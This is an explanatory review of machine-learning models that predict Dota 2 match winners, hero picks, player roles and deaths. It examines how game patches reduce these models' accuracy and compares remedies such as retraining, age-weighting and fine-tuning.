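Valve introduced its own win prediction graph for spectators in March 2018 as part of Dota Plus, a paid subscription. In another paper, Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues cite it as an example of the graphs that many esports now include to make matches easier to follow. Hodge and colleagues found no published details of Valve's data or method. They cite an outside test on 72 professional matches. At the halfway point, Valve's graph predicted the winner in 68 percent of them and the testers' own model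 in 71 percent. The difference is about two matches, which is too small to show which was better.

Valve reveals a little more about the other parts of Dota Plus. On its Dota 2 website, Valve says the Plus Assistant bases its item and ability suggestions on data from "millions of recent games". In summer 2018, Dot Esports reported that a new page showed every hero's pick rate and win rate over the previous two weeks.

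A two-week window requires no model retraining after a patch, but it takes two weeks to adapt fully. If a patch raises a hero's win rate from 48 to 54 percent and players pick the hero equally often before and after, the page will show 51 percent after one week and 54 percent after two. A shorter window would adapt sooner but give noisier figures for unpopular heroes.

Independent developers face the same limits as academics. The free website *dota2 predictor* recommends a last pick, and its developer describes it as up to date with current patches and about 60 percent accurate. The developer tried several algorithms, including neural networks, and none did better than logistic regression.

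Predicting the winner during a live broadcast also requires getting the data in time. The public spectator feed usually runs two minutes behind the match, so Hodge and colleagues needed the Hamburg organizers to let their software join each match as an observer. Replays also contained more detail than the live feed, so the team had to train its models only on inputs that would be available live.

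Broadcasters may not want the most accurate prediction possible. Hodge and colleagues observe that viewers would have little reason to keep watching if a graph showed the winner with certainty after five minutes. They proposed showing audiences predictions of different accuracy to find out which ones viewers enjoyed most.

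## Predicting what players choose and do

A model that predicts winners can recommend a hero, but predicting which hero a captain will pick requires a model of people's choices, including their bad ones. Researchers have built such models for hero picks, roles and movement, and related models that predict when a hero is about to die. A patch reduces the accuracy of some more than others, because they rely on different facts about the game and its players.

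### The best pick and the likely pick

Suppose a captain has the last pick of a draft and is considering three heroes, A, B and C. The teammate who will play the hero has played hundreds of matches with A, an average number with B and none with C.

| Hero | Chance that the captain picks it | Chance of winning, average player | Chance of winning, this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 51% | 53% |
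| B | 10% | 54% | 54% |
| C | 2% | 55% | 48% |

The figures are invented, but they reflect what Segan and colleagues found in Heroes of the Storm, where experienced players lost about 7 percentage points on a hero they had never played and gained 2 to 3 points on heroes they played a lot. A model that predicts the winner would recommend C if it ignored the players and B if it included them. A model of the captain's behavior would predict A, probably correctly.

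Match records list every pick, so predictions of which hero a player will pick are easy to check. Hero recommendations are much harder to check, because nobody can see how the match would have gone with a different hero.

Segan and colleagues found a partial way around this, using 300 real drafts. They had a program search for winning heroes without considering who would play them. Models based only on the heroes gave its drafts a 63 percent chance of beating the players' own. But the players later did 1.6 points worse on the heroes the program had assigned them than on the heroes they had picked themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. They later did 2.8 points better on heroes chosen by another program, which took each player's history into account.

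The players' picks could therefore be improved, but by far less than a hero-only model predicts. Even the 2.8 points may differ from what a team would gain by following the program, because the later results come from matches in which people chose those heroes freely.

### Hero picks

Summerville, Cook and Steenhuisen (2016) wrote the best-known study of which heroes teams are likely to pick, *Draft-Analysis of the Ancients*. They wanted to help commentators and coaches, who care more about what a team will do than what it should do. They used 1,518 professional drafts from October to December 2015, all on patch 6.85, when the game had 111 heroes and a draft had 20 picks and bans.

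One study compared three Bayes nets, which here amount to tables of probabilities, with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. The network processed each draft as an 80-word sentence, with four words per choice: pick or ban, step number, team and hero.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy on test drafts |
|---|---|---|
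| Simplest Bayes net | How often each hero comes up | 4.95% |
| Step-number Bayes net | How often each hero comes up at this step | 10.05% |
| Full Bayes net | Step, team, pick or ban, and the previous choice | 11.48% |
| Recurrent network | All earlier choices in the draft | 11.94% |

A model that uses only the draft's step number gets 84 percent of the way to the best score. Most of what these models can predict is therefore the shared meta, or which heroes teams currently consider worth an early ban or a late pick, and a patch can change that overnight. The recurrent network correctly predicted about 13 more of the 2,780 test choices than the full Bayes net, although its lead was larger in cross-validation. The network helped most late in the draft, when it had more earlier choices as input. On the final pick, it was up to 2.4 times as accurate as the step-number model.

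The full Bayes net also shows why a longer memory is hard to learn from so few drafts. It had 8,880 table entries before including any previous choices, nearly six for every draft in the data, and each previous choice added multiplies that number by 111.

Summerville and colleagues also transcribed the commentary on 23 professional drafts and found 101 firm predictions. Commentators were right about 31 percent of the time under lenient scoring and 13 percent under strict scoring. Their accuracy falls below 7 percent if choices they didn't predict count as misses. None of these figures can be compared fairly with the models' accuracy, because the models had to guess every time, while commentators could stay silent when they were unsure.

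Summerville and colleagues expected their models for predicting hero picks to confuse heroes with similar jobs, such as those who assassinate opponents from the middle lane. They found no such pattern, because teams chose these heroes at very different points in the draft. Knowing that two heroes play alike may help a model estimate their strength but add little to its predictions of when a captain will pick them.

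Gourdeau and Archambault (2019) also studied Dota 2 in *Discriminative neural network for hero selection in professional Heroes of the Storm*. They trained a network to distinguish real professional drafts from drafts whose latest choice had been replaced with a random legal one. To predict the next choice, they tried each available hero and ranked the heroes by the network's score for the resulting draft. Their 10,250 Dota 2 drafts run from patch 7.00 to 7.20. The network receives the patch number as an input, so it can learn from all the patches together while still accounting for differences between them.

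The network's first guess was correct 7.5 percent of the time. The actual choice was among its top three guesses 17.6 percent of the time and among its top ten 39.3 percent of the time. For Heroes of the Storm, the choice was in the top three 30.4 percent of the time, but the data for that game included only 82 heroes, and professionals almost completely ignored more than a third of them. By contrast, Summerville and colleagues found that Dota 2 teams picked or banned 93 percent of heroes in the qualifiers for the 2016 International.

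Gourdeau and Archambault also tested their method on the earlier patch 6.85 drafts, where it scored 10.0 percent with one guess and 21.6 percent with three. It is unclear whether this improves on the older scores, because Summerville and colleagues label theirs as top-three accuracy, but the 4.95 percent looks more like the result of a single guess. A hero can come up only once in a draft's 20 choices, so always naming the same hero is right at most 5 percent of the time. With three fixed guesses, 4.95 percent would mean that the three most common heroes each came up in only about a third of drafts. The newer method did slightly worse on the same data if the older scores are for single guesses, but nearly twice as well if they are for three.

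Gourdeau and Archambault propose using the network's score to measure a draft's quality, but this conflates how likely a draft is with how good it is. A popular hero makes a draft look professional whether or not that hero helps the team win. Likelihood and quality differ most just after a patch, when captains may still be picking the heroes that were best before it.

### Roles

Earlier researchers inferred players' roles from kills, gold and similar statistics, but a carry who is losing badly can look like a support. One group had to add categories for players who did very badly or weren't really playing.

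Demediuk, York and colleagues (2019), in *Role Identification for Accurate Analysis in Dota 2*, tried to avoid this by using signs of what a player intended. They measured how much of the first ten minutes each player spent in each lane, what share of the team's gold and experience the player received, and the order in which the player upgraded abilities. If an ability *A* reaches level *i* when the hero is at level *H*, its priority is

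*A*ᵢ = *i* / *H*

In their example, a player who raises Earthshaker's Fissure ability to level 4 by hero level 7 gets 4/7, or 0.57. One who waits until hero level 14 gets 4/14, or 0.29.

They then ran clustering algorithms, which group similar cases without labels, on each kind of measurement separately. A player's role is the combination of the three resulting groups, such as low resources, off lane and early Fissure. In 654 professional and semi-professional matches, Earthshaker was mostly a support. He received the share of resources typical of a team's top two earners in only 16 matches, and he played all 16 in the middle lane or the safe lane, where a team's main carry usually goes.

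These groups match what experienced players would expect, but Demediuk and colleagues give no accuracy score because they had no agreed list of correct roles to compare with. Some groups also reflect things other than roles. For example, one of the five ability groups consists of matches that probably ended before Earthshaker could learn his strongest ability. Using shares of gold also doesn't entirely remove the effect of performance, since a carry who keeps dying will receive a smaller share than one who doesn't.

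Ability order is the part of the method most likely to be affected by patches. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues point out that the method represents an ability only by its place in a hero's list. If Valve replaced Fissure with a healing spell, players' upgrades would still produce a number for that slot, but an early upgrade might now indicate a different kind of support. Researchers would have to repeat the clustering for that hero.

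Demediuk and colleagues anticipated this by discarding matches from before patch 7.07. That patch made the last major change to Earthshaker's talents, the bonuses players choose as a hero gains levels. The remaining matches covered 13 months, including most of the period when Valve released patches every two weeks. The lane and gold measurements mean the same thing for every hero, so redesigning one hero affects them less. But a new map or a change in how the game divides gold would shift them for all heroes.

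### Deaths within five seconds

A death follows from players' choices, though the player who dies rarely chooses it. For example, one player strays too far from the team, and opponents decide to attack. Broadcasters would like a few seconds' warning of a death so they can point the camera at the right place.

In *Time to Die*, Katona, Spick and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 7,311 professional and semi-professional matches to estimate each hero's chance of dying within five seconds. The network receives 287 numbers for each of the ten heroes, including health, position, distance to other heroes, and whether the enemy has seen the hero in the last ten seconds. The first layers process every hero in the same way, and later layers combine the ten results. Because the network uses information about both teams that no player has during a match, it estimates the danger a hero is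 in rather than the danger the player perceives.

Only about 1 percent of the test cases were followed by a death within five seconds. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, the network caught 73 percent of those cases (a recall of 0.725), and 38 percent of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.377). Some false alarms would still be useful to a broadcaster, because an alarm counts as false even if the hero dies after six seconds or barely escapes.

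Ringer, Missaoui and colleagues (2023) revisited death prediction in *Time to Die 2*, using 9,822 matches, all from patch 7.27. They replaced the one-hot hero columns with embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that the network learns for each hero. They did the same for items and added status effects, such as whether an enemy had stunned the hero. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall at an alarm threshold of 0.5, while average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds.

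| Version of the model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Retuned | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| With embeddings | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| With embeddings and status effects | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Same, without hero identities | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Same, without item identities | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
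| With the last five seconds of play | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The rise in F1 from 0.17 to 0.62 overstates the progress. The 2019 network had an F1 of about 0.50 on its own test matches at its own threshold of 0.9. Ringer and colleagues also trained the original design from scratch on their new data, so its low score doesn't show how a network trained on old matches performs on a later patch.

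It is also unclear how much hero and item identities matter. Removing either lowers F1 considerably, and Ringer and colleagues conclude that both are fairly important. But average precision rises slightly when either is missing, which suggests that a higher alarm threshold might recover much of the lost F1. Similarly, Katona and colleagues found that adding hero identities and abilities raised average precision only from 0.537 to 0.545, while 15 basic numbers such as health, gold and position were enough to reach 0.500.

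A model that predicts deaths may depend less on which heroes are currently popular than a model that predicts picks, but it still depends on the rules of combat. Version 7.42 weakened most damaging spells and changed every hero's health, so a hero with 500 health standing near two enemies is probably in less danger than before. The danger also depends on the meta, including whether players in that position usually attack or go back to collecting gold.

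### Movement, items and imitation

Most research on movement describes behavior rather than predicting where players will go next. *Skill-Based Differences in Spatio-Temporal Team Behavior in Defence of The Ancients 2* (2016) measures how often players move between zones of the map and how widely a team spreads out, and groups matches by how such measurements change over time. According to Ringer and colleagues, its main finding is that spread and position both differ between skill levels. A movement model trained on experts may therefore misjudge beginners even when both play the same version of the game.

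*Computer Vision for MOBA Analytics* (2026) examines when opponents can see a player on the map, using video from the 2025 International. Players with the same hero and role differed in how visible they were, which may reflect personal style, though their teammates and opponents also differed. All the matches come from one tournament, so some of the patterns may be specific to that patch.

Item purchases are harder to interpret as choices. Demediuk and colleagues left items out of their model of player roles partly because purchases depend on how well a player is doing, and partly because there were 162 items to represent. A model that predicts the next purchase would have to separate what a player wanted from what the player could afford, and keep up as Valve adds and removes items. Ringer and colleagues found that item IDs ran to almost 1,500 although the game had only about 200 items,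 because the IDs of discarded items are not reused.

Imitation learning covers all these behaviors at once. Researchers train a network to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation, such as moving, casting a spell or buying an item. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026) released suitable data in *Esports World Model Dataset*. For 303 professional Dota 2 matches, they provide video of what each of the ten players saw, every order the players gave, and the full state of the game, all synchronized. They suggest using such records to train computer-controlled teammates and opponents that behave like people.

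The separate views are valuable because teammates share vision but point their cameras at different places. A network trained on the full game state could learn to react to enemies the player couldn't see. But 303 matches is a small sample for a game this varied, with 3,030 individual performances, or about 24 per hero if all heroes were equally popular. The matches come from events in 2025 and 2026, so they span at least one major patch, and all predate 7.42.

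### Players respond to the meta

Forecasting what Dota 2 players will do can change what they do, because they copy one another and look for ways to beat whatever is popular. The earlier example of rock-paper-scissors heroes shows how this affects a model. In this imaginary game, each side has one hero, the favored hero wins 60 percent of the time, and each side has an even chance if both have the same hero.

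| Hero | Share of picks, month 1 | Win rate, month 1 | Share of picks, month 2 | Win rate, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60% | 50% | 20% | 46% |
| Paper | 20% | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Scissors | 20% | 46% | 20% | 54% |

Suppose the heroes were Rock, Paper and Scissors, and no patch changed them. Rock is popular in the first month, so Paper wins more often than it loses. Players notice and switch to Paper, which makes Scissors the best choice. A pick model trained on the first month predicts Rock much too often in the second, and a model of average win rates recommends Paper, which now only breaks even. Hero popularity and average win rates have gone out of date without a patch. The chance of Paper beating Rock has not changed, so a model that had learned the individual match-ups would still be correct for any given pair.

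The same feedback happens faster in professional drafts. Summerville and colleagues note that a team may ban a hero because it expects the opponent to pick that hero. The ban prevents the pick, so a correct forecast can look wrong.

A player who always picks the same hero is easy to predict, but opponents can also easily ban that hero. Segan and colleagues found that when opponents or teammates take or ban a player's best hero first, that player does 2.0 percentage points worse than the draft alone predicts. This happened to 16 percent of players in their games. Of the additions to their drafting program that they tested separately, only banning opponents' best heroes helped in both sets of matches.

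### Habit, skill and the shared meta

The two Dota 2 pick models, one by Summerville and colleagues and the other by Gourdeau and Archambault, do not include players' histories, so they capture almost nothing about individuals. They can learn that a hero is popular, but not that a particular captain dislikes it.

Data from Heroes of the Storm suggest that this leaves out a lot. The table compares people's real picks with those of the program that ignored who was playing. It covers the 300 drafts described above, in which every player had at least 50 earlier games.

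| | Players' own picks | Program that ignores players |
|---|---|---|
| Never played the hero before | 3.2% | 18.5% |
| Fewer than five games on the hero | 13.1% | 33.2% |
| Median earlier games on the hero | 41 | 15 |

The gap shows that people stay close to the heroes they know, so a pick model could rule out many heroes for a given player, however strong the current patch makes them. The gap doesn't measure how much accuracy such a model would gain from player histories, because the program was designed to win rather than to predict picks.

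A player's style can be measured in fewer games than their skill, but the measurement goes out of date sooner. Nine other people affect each result, so a player needs about 74 games on a hero before half of the variation in win-loss records reflects the player rather than luck. Reaching the same threshold takes 3.4 games for damage dealt to enemy heroes and 1.5 for protection given to allies. But Segan and colleagues estimate that a profile built from 100 games of such statistics loses half its precision in about 10 days, while a 100-game win-loss record takes about six years without play to lose half.

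Over a year, players' skill on frequently played heroes had a correlation of 0.74 with its earlier level, compared with 0.85 for the general strength of heroes. Researchers therefore can't measure individual skill once and assume it holds through every patch. Dota 2's larger patches might make hero strength less stable than player skill, by changing the strength of heroes more than players' ability to use them.

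Summerville and colleagues suggest training some models on a single patch and others on years of matches, then weighing their predictions against each other. Some hero pairings work well in any version, such as heroes who reduce armor with heroes who deal physical damage, although their popularity may rise and fall. A model of a particular team may have to use the long history, because Cook and colleagues estimate that a single patch provides only a few dozen of that team's matches.

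## What happens when a model meets a later patch

A patch can make a model outdated by changing what players pick, what those picks achieve, or both. For a model that predicts the winner from the draft, let *x* be the ten heroes and *y* the result. The probability of seeing a line-up and a result together is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) is how often players choose line-up *x*, and P(*y* | *x*) is the chance of result *y* with that line-up. Statisticians call a change in P(*x*) alone covariate shift, and a change in P(*y* | *x*) concept drift.

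In an early account of the problem from 2017, Cook and colleagues warned that patches would affect any system that relies on the meta, including bots, automated commentary and draft analysis. They observed that existing work generally did nothing to keep up with patches, but they offered no measurements. A few researchers have since tested models on later versions, mostly in other games.

### Changes in picks and changes in results

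Suppose a fifth of teams use a certain hero and win 55 percent of their matches. Valve then weakens the hero, and half of those teams drop it.

| | Teams with the hero | Win rate with the hero | Teams that have the hero and win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 20% | 55% | 11.0% |
| Only picks change | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Only results change | 20% | 48% | 9.6% |
| Both change | 10% | 48% | 4.8% |

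If only the hero's pick rate changes, a model that predicts winners stays accurate for that hero, but a model that predicts picks gives it twice its actual pick rate. If only the hero's win rate changes, the pick model stays accurate, but the winner model overestimates the chance of winning by 7 percentage points for the fifth of teams that have the hero. If both change, the winner model makes the same 7-point error for only a tenth of teams. When players abandon a weakened hero, the winner model's overall accuracy therefore falls less, but its advice about that hero is just as bad.

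In real data, changes in heroes' strength are usually hard to separate from changes in how often players choose them, because a hero's average win rate depends on who else is in the match. In League of Legends, He and colleagues found that Lucian's win rate fell after patch 5.19, which strengthened many other champions, while Vayne's rose. They suggest that Vayne did well against the strengthened champions and Lucian did badly. The changes in win rate may have come partly from those champions' new strength and partly from players choosing them more often. In a model whose only input is Lucian, both effects would appear as concept drift. A model with all ten champions as input could in principle separate them, but this would require results for the same line-ups before and after the patch, and few line-ups occur even twice.

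### Describing heroes by their abilities

Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues tried to build a Dota 2 model that keeps working after a patch. They sort changes to the game into three kinds, according to what each does to a model:

- A breaking change stops the model from producing any result until someone alters its design. A new hero does this to a model with one-hot inputs, which has no column for it.
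- An impactful change lets the model run but makes it much less accurate. Valve might redesign a healer as an attacker, for example, without changing the hero's identity number.
- An unimpactful change makes no real difference to accuracy.

Whether a change is breaking, impactful or unimpactful depends on the model as well as the patch. For example, a new hero doesn't break a live model that uses only team totals. Breaking changes are usually easy to spot, but a researcher may have to test the model on matches from the new version to tell an impactful change from an unimpactful one.

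The researchers replaced each hero's identity number with a description of its abilities. OpenDota keeps old copies of its hero and ability data, so they could recover the abilities as they were in each version from 7.27 to 7.33. The entries were inconsistent, and the same effect might appear as a slow of 30 or as a speed bonus of −30. The researchers compared the names by hand and wrote a script to standardize them, which they admit could introduce errors. They also added each hero's attributes to the entries for its abilities.

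They then grouped the abilities from versions 7.27 to 7.31 using k-means clustering, which sorts entries by similarity into a chosen number of groups. They used one measure of fit to narrow the number of groups to between 40 and 75, and a second to choose 68. An ability from a later version joins the group with the nearest center, so the number of groups stays the same.

A hero's description counts how many of its abilities fall into each group. In the researchers' example there are three groups, and a hero has two abilities in the first and one in the third:

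(1, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1)

With 68 groups, every hero, even a newly released one, can be described by a list of 68 numbers that count its abilities in each group. If Valve replaces an ability with one from a different group, two of the counts change. Adding the lists of a team's five heroes gives 68 counts for the whole team.

To test this, the researchers collected 61,254 professional matches played since June 2020 and trained three neural networks to predict each team's final number of kills. The first network received only the length of the match, the second received the length and the heroes in one-hot form, and the third received the length and the ability counts.

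The researchers trained the networks on 27,171 matches from versions 7.27 to 7.31 and used another 6,793 to monitor training. They kept versions 7.32 and 7.33 out of both the clustering and the training, and chose them for the test because 7.32 added a hero, Muerta, and 7.33 introduced the Universal attribute type. The table shows the reported AUC.

| Input besides match length | 7.27–7.31 (8,491 matches) | 7.32 (16,564 matches) | 7.33 (2,235 matches) |
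|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hero identities | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ability counts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

They conclude that ability counts can keep models accurate for longer and give them more information than hero identities do. A score that holds steady through a patch as large as 7.33 would be impressive, but the experiment has several weaknesses.

### What the experiment shows

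The network with hero identities was no better than chance to begin with, so it can't show how such models lose accuracy after a patch. It predicted the same number of kills for both teams in all but 403 of about 27,000 test matches, and in those 403 the difference was a single kill. Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues suspect that it gave the heroes very little weight.

The hero-identity network probably failed to learn for reasons beyond its one-hot encoding, since other researchers have predicted winners from one-hot heroes with an AUC of about 0.7. The network's design may have contributed. Its six hidden layers use the sigmoid function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training signals tend to shrink as they pass back through such layers, so the early layers learn slowly. The ability network had the same layers and did learn, perhaps because ability counts are larger than the zeros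 and ones of a one-hot list. A fair comparison would start with a hero-identity network that works on the old versions and then measure how much its performance drops on the new ones.

It is also unclear what the 0.85 measures, because AUC needs two classes, such as wins and losses, and the researchers do not explain how they turned a number of kills into classes. If the classes were matches with many kills and matches with few, the network given only match length should have scored well above 0.50, because long matches tend to have more kills. Its score makes more sense if the test was to identify which team got more kills, since a network that predicts the same number for both teams would score 0.50.

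If so, the 0.85 is surprisingly high. The team with more kills usually wins, yet models that predict the winner from the draft rarely get an AUC much above 0.7. Some heroes collect kills whether or not their team wins, which could explain part of the difference. Someone should repeat the experiment with a clearly defined measure, such as the average error in kills, before relying on the result.

The networks also use the length of the match, which nobody knows until it ends. In *How Could They Win?* (2024), Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues trained new networks with the same ability groups but added the winner as an input. When they also added match length, the error score for kills on test matches fell by more than a third, from 0.0114 to 0.0073.

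The 2024 study also offers a way around the problem by predicting the match length first, separately for each possible winner. In one professional game, the system predicted that if Radiant won, it would win at about 20 minutes with 25 kills to 9. Radiant won after 21 minutes and 36 seconds, with 23 kills to 7. One game proves little, but it shows how broadcasters could use such a network before a match ends. The study provides no further evidence about patches because its training and test matches both came from patches 7.27 to 7.32, with no patch held out.

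The original test may also have included few matches with Muerta, the new hero. Valve can keep a hero out of Captain's Mode for months, as it did with Kez, so professionals may hardly have played Muerta on 7.32. The researchers give one score for the whole version, which doesn't show how well the network handled a hero it had never seen.

Ability counts can also miss changes in an ability's strength. If Valve cuts an ability's damage from 300 to 250, the ability may stay in the same group, leaving the hero's description unchanged. The method should therefore work better for redesigned abilities than for small nerfs. Adding up the counts for a team's heroes also hides which hero has which abilities. For example, a team of (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) has the same total as a team of two (1, 1, 1) heroes. The counts also leave out changes to items, the map and the economy. Pedrassoli Chitayat and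 colleagues acknowledge that a large enough redesign of the game would require new groups, which would break any model built on the old ones.

### Tests on later versions of other games

The best measurements of how draft models age come from Heroes of the Storm. Segan and colleagues trained a draft-only model on games from before 10 February 2026. It predicted the winner correctly in 57.19 percent of games that spring, 56.94 percent in the summer and 57.22 percent on a new patch in the autumn. The standard errors are below 0.2 points, so the model was about as accurate after the patch as in the spring.

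The test was fairly easy, though. The researchers left out games with the patch's new hero. They also recalculated the hero win rates among the model's inputs after each update, so the model may have received new information even though its weights were fixed.

In a longer test that simulated 2.8 years of use, however, a draft model without maintenance lost 1.00 percentage point of accuracy, about a seventh of its lead over a coin flip. Retraining after every three to six updates prevented nearly all of the loss.

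A simple calculation gives a loss of similar size. Let *r* be the correlation between heroes' strengths before and after a series of patches. If strengths remain equally spread out, a model that relies on the old ones keeps roughly a fraction *r* of its lead over a coin flip:

new accuracy ≈ 50% + *r* × (old accuracy − 50%)

Hero strengths in Heroes of the Storm had a correlation of 0.85 over a year. If a model's margin above 50 percent shrinks in proportion to that correlation, a model with 57.2 percent accuracy should fall to about 56.1 percent. A Dota 2 draft model with 60 percent accuracy would fall to 58.5 percent at the same correlation, or to 55 percent at a correlation of 0.5. This formula ignores changes in how heroes work together, but researchers could use it to estimate how much a patch like 7.42 reduces accuracy without having to train a model. They would need only enough public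 matches to compare win rates before and after the patch.

Information about players goes out of date much faster. Adding players' histories improved accuracy by 5.91 points in the summer games, but using week-old records reduced that gain by about 1.2 points. A week without updating the player records therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than 2.8 years without retraining the draft model did.

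Accuracy can also understate the damage, because it measures only whether the model favored the right team. Log loss is stricter and penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The improvement in log loss from player histories was 12 percent smaller on the new patch than in the summer, while the improvement in accuracy was only 7 percent smaller. Segan and colleagues have registered a further test on updates released after 27 September 2026.

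*Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* compares a model fitted once with the same model refitted as new results arrive. Each score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so lower is better and a constant 50 percent prediction scores 0.25. The model scored 0.2261 when fitted once and 0.2208 with refitting, which increased its lead over the constant prediction by about a fifth. However, the two scores may cover different games. The model also uses only the teams' results and the draft order, not champions, so roster changes could explain the improvement as well as patches could.

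Losses this small would be hard to detect in professional Dota 2. A researcher would need to test the model on about 9,600 matches to distinguish a drop in accuracy from 60 to 59 percent from chance variation, and professionals play fewer matches than that on a typical version.

### How little data a version provides

The 61,254 matches that Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues collected cover seven versions, for an average of about 8,750 each. The actual numbers range from 2,235 for 7.33, which was still new, to 16,915 for 7.32. (The counts for the separate versions add up to 1,159 more than the stated total, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

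Suppose the game has 120 equally popular heroes. Ten of them appear in each match, so in 8,750 matches each hero appears

8,750 × 10 / 120 ≈ 730 times

A win rate measured over 730 matches has a standard error of √(0.25 / 730), or about 1.9 percentage points. There are 7,140 possible pairs of heroes, and each match has 20 pairs of allies, so each pair of allies appears

8,750 × 20 / 7,140 ≈ 25 times

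That gives a standard error of 10 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data.

| Matches | Appearances per hero | Standard error | Appearances per allied pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,235 (version 7.33) | 186 | 3.7 points | 6 | 20 points |
| 8,750 (average version) | 729 | 1.9 points | 25 | 10 points |
| 61,254 (all seven versions) | 5,105 | 0.7 points | 172 | 3.8 points |
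| 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 0.2 points | 2,801 | 0.9 points |

Comparing a hero's win rate across two average versions is even less precise, because both measurements contain errors. The standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so the win rate would have to change by about 5 points to stand out clearly from chance. Most heroes' true changes may well be smaller. Measuring the win rate of each pair of allies to within one point is impractical, because it would take data from roughly 100 average versions. Players also pick heroes unevenly, which leaves less data on the unpopular ones, and smaller patches divide each version's data further.

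Public matches can supplement the professional ones. In *Win Prediction in Esports*, Hodge, Devlin and colleagues (2017) combined 270 professional matches with 1,663 public ones from about the top 0.2 percent of players, all from a period without a major patch. They trained on all but the 113 matches of the Kiev Major, a professional tournament, and then predicted the results of those 113. The table shows the best result for each kind of input.

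| Input | Mixed test matches | Professional tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| State of the match at 20 minutes | 76.2% | 75.2% |

With only 113 tournament matches, the standard errors are more than 4 points, so neither gap is reliable. The result at 20 minutes is still encouraging, because a lead seems to mean much the same in both kinds of match. The hero result of 55.8 percent is weaker than it looks, because the researchers got it by trying several methods and ways of selecting heroes. Logistic regression with all the heroes as inputs predicted only 47.8 percent of the tournament matches correctly. Pedrassoli Chitayat (2025), in *Applying Machine Learning to Enhance Esport Broadcast Narratives*, warns that models trained on amateur matches often do worse on professional ones.

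Downloading a million public matches takes 500 days at OpenDota's free limit, and Valve would release several new versions of the game in that time.

### When to discard old matches

Hodge and colleagues write that a new patch may force researchers to discard their earlier data. That removes outdated results, but it leaves a small sample in which chance plays a larger part. A better approach is to combine the old and new win rates, with weights that depend on how reliable each one is. Let *v* be the square of a win rate's standard error and *δ* the typical change in a hero's true win rate between versions. The weight on the old win rate that gives the smallest expected error is

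*w* = *v*(new) / (*v*(new) + *v*(old) + *δ*²)

The rest of the weight goes to the new win rate. Suppose the hero appeared 5,000 times in earlier versions and patches typically change win rates by 3 percentage points.

| Appearances since the patch | Typical error, new matches only | Typical error, old matches only | Typical error, best mixture | Weight on old matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.1 points | 2.6 points | 72% |
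| 729 | 1.9 points | 3.1 points | 1.6 points | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 3.1 points | 0.7 points | 5% |

In this example, the pre-patch win rate is a better guide than the new one until the hero has appeared about 260 times since the patch. For a hero of average popularity, that takes about 3,200 professional matches, more than a third of an average version. During that period, a researcher who discarded all pre-patch data on the day of the patch would do worse than one who kept using the old win rate.

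The right weight also differs between heroes. If the patch notes list no changes to a hero and its win rate typically changes by only 1 point, the old matches should have 70 percent of the weight after 729 new appearances. For a hero with new abilities, *δ* is much larger, so the old matches should get little weight. A researcher can use the notes to decide how much weight to give each hero's old matches, even if the notes are never an input to the model.

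### Comparing the remedies

Retraining on recent matches has the best evidence, which comes from the Heroes of the Storm simulation, but Segan and colleagues had millions of games to train on. A researcher who retrains on professional Dota 2 matches soon after a patch must either include matches from older versions or accept very noisy estimates.

Weighting matches by age avoids a sharp cutoff. The League of Legends study tracks each team's recent form with a running average:

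new form = (1 − *λ*) × old form + *λ* × latest result

In an earlier basketball model of this kind, the estimated values of *λ* were 0.043 for one side and 0.025 for the other, so a result lost half its weight after about 16 and 27 games respectively. This suits gradual changes, such as players' shifting tastes, better than patches, because a match from the day before a patch has almost the same weight as one from the day after. When a patch is released, researchers could fix this by also reducing the weight of all earlier matches.

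The same study suggests that predictions get worse when a model discards too much past information. A model that used only recent form scored 0.2382, worse than two models that gave each team a fixed strength, which scored 0.2326 and 0.2286. The model that combined recent form with a stable strength did best, at 0.2261. These results concern teams, but a hero's strength may also have a stable part and a changing part.

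Another option is to give the model information about the patch. The patch number that Gourdeau and Archambault used doesn't help with the next version, because the model has learned nothing about the new number. Values such as the hero attributes that Viggiato and Bezemer used are more promising. A model that has learned how health affects winning can apply this to a hero whose health has changed. Their model uses decision trees, however, which treat any value above the highest in training as if it were the highest. It therefore couldn't account for how far a patch moves a hero outside the old range.

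Fine-tuning starts with the old model's weights and continues training on new matches. The model keeps most of what it learned earlier about heroes that rarely appear in the new data, so the result resembles the mixture of old and new win rates described above. OpenAI used a related technique, called surgery, to continue training its agents as the game changed. None of the Dota 2 prediction studies discussed so far tested fine-tuning across a patch. The first matches on a new version include a lot of experimentation and unfixed bugs, which a model could learn as if they were permanent.

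On the day a hero is released, a model can make predictions specific to that hero only if it uses descriptions of the hero's abilities. Researchers who study the card game Magic: The Gathering face the same problem when new cards are released. *DraftFM* (2026) points out that a model which learns a separate representation for each card has none for a card it has never seen, however well it predicts choices among familiar cards.

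| Remedy | New hero on the first day | Small change to a number | Evidence from a later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent matches | No | Yes, after enough matches | Heroes of the Storm: prevented nearly all of a 1-point loss |
| Weight matches by age | No | Yes, gradually | League of Legends: indirect, for teams only |
| Add patch data | Only if the data describe the hero | Yes, if the data include that number | No separate test |
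| Fine-tune | No | Yes, after some new matches | No test in Dota 2 prediction |
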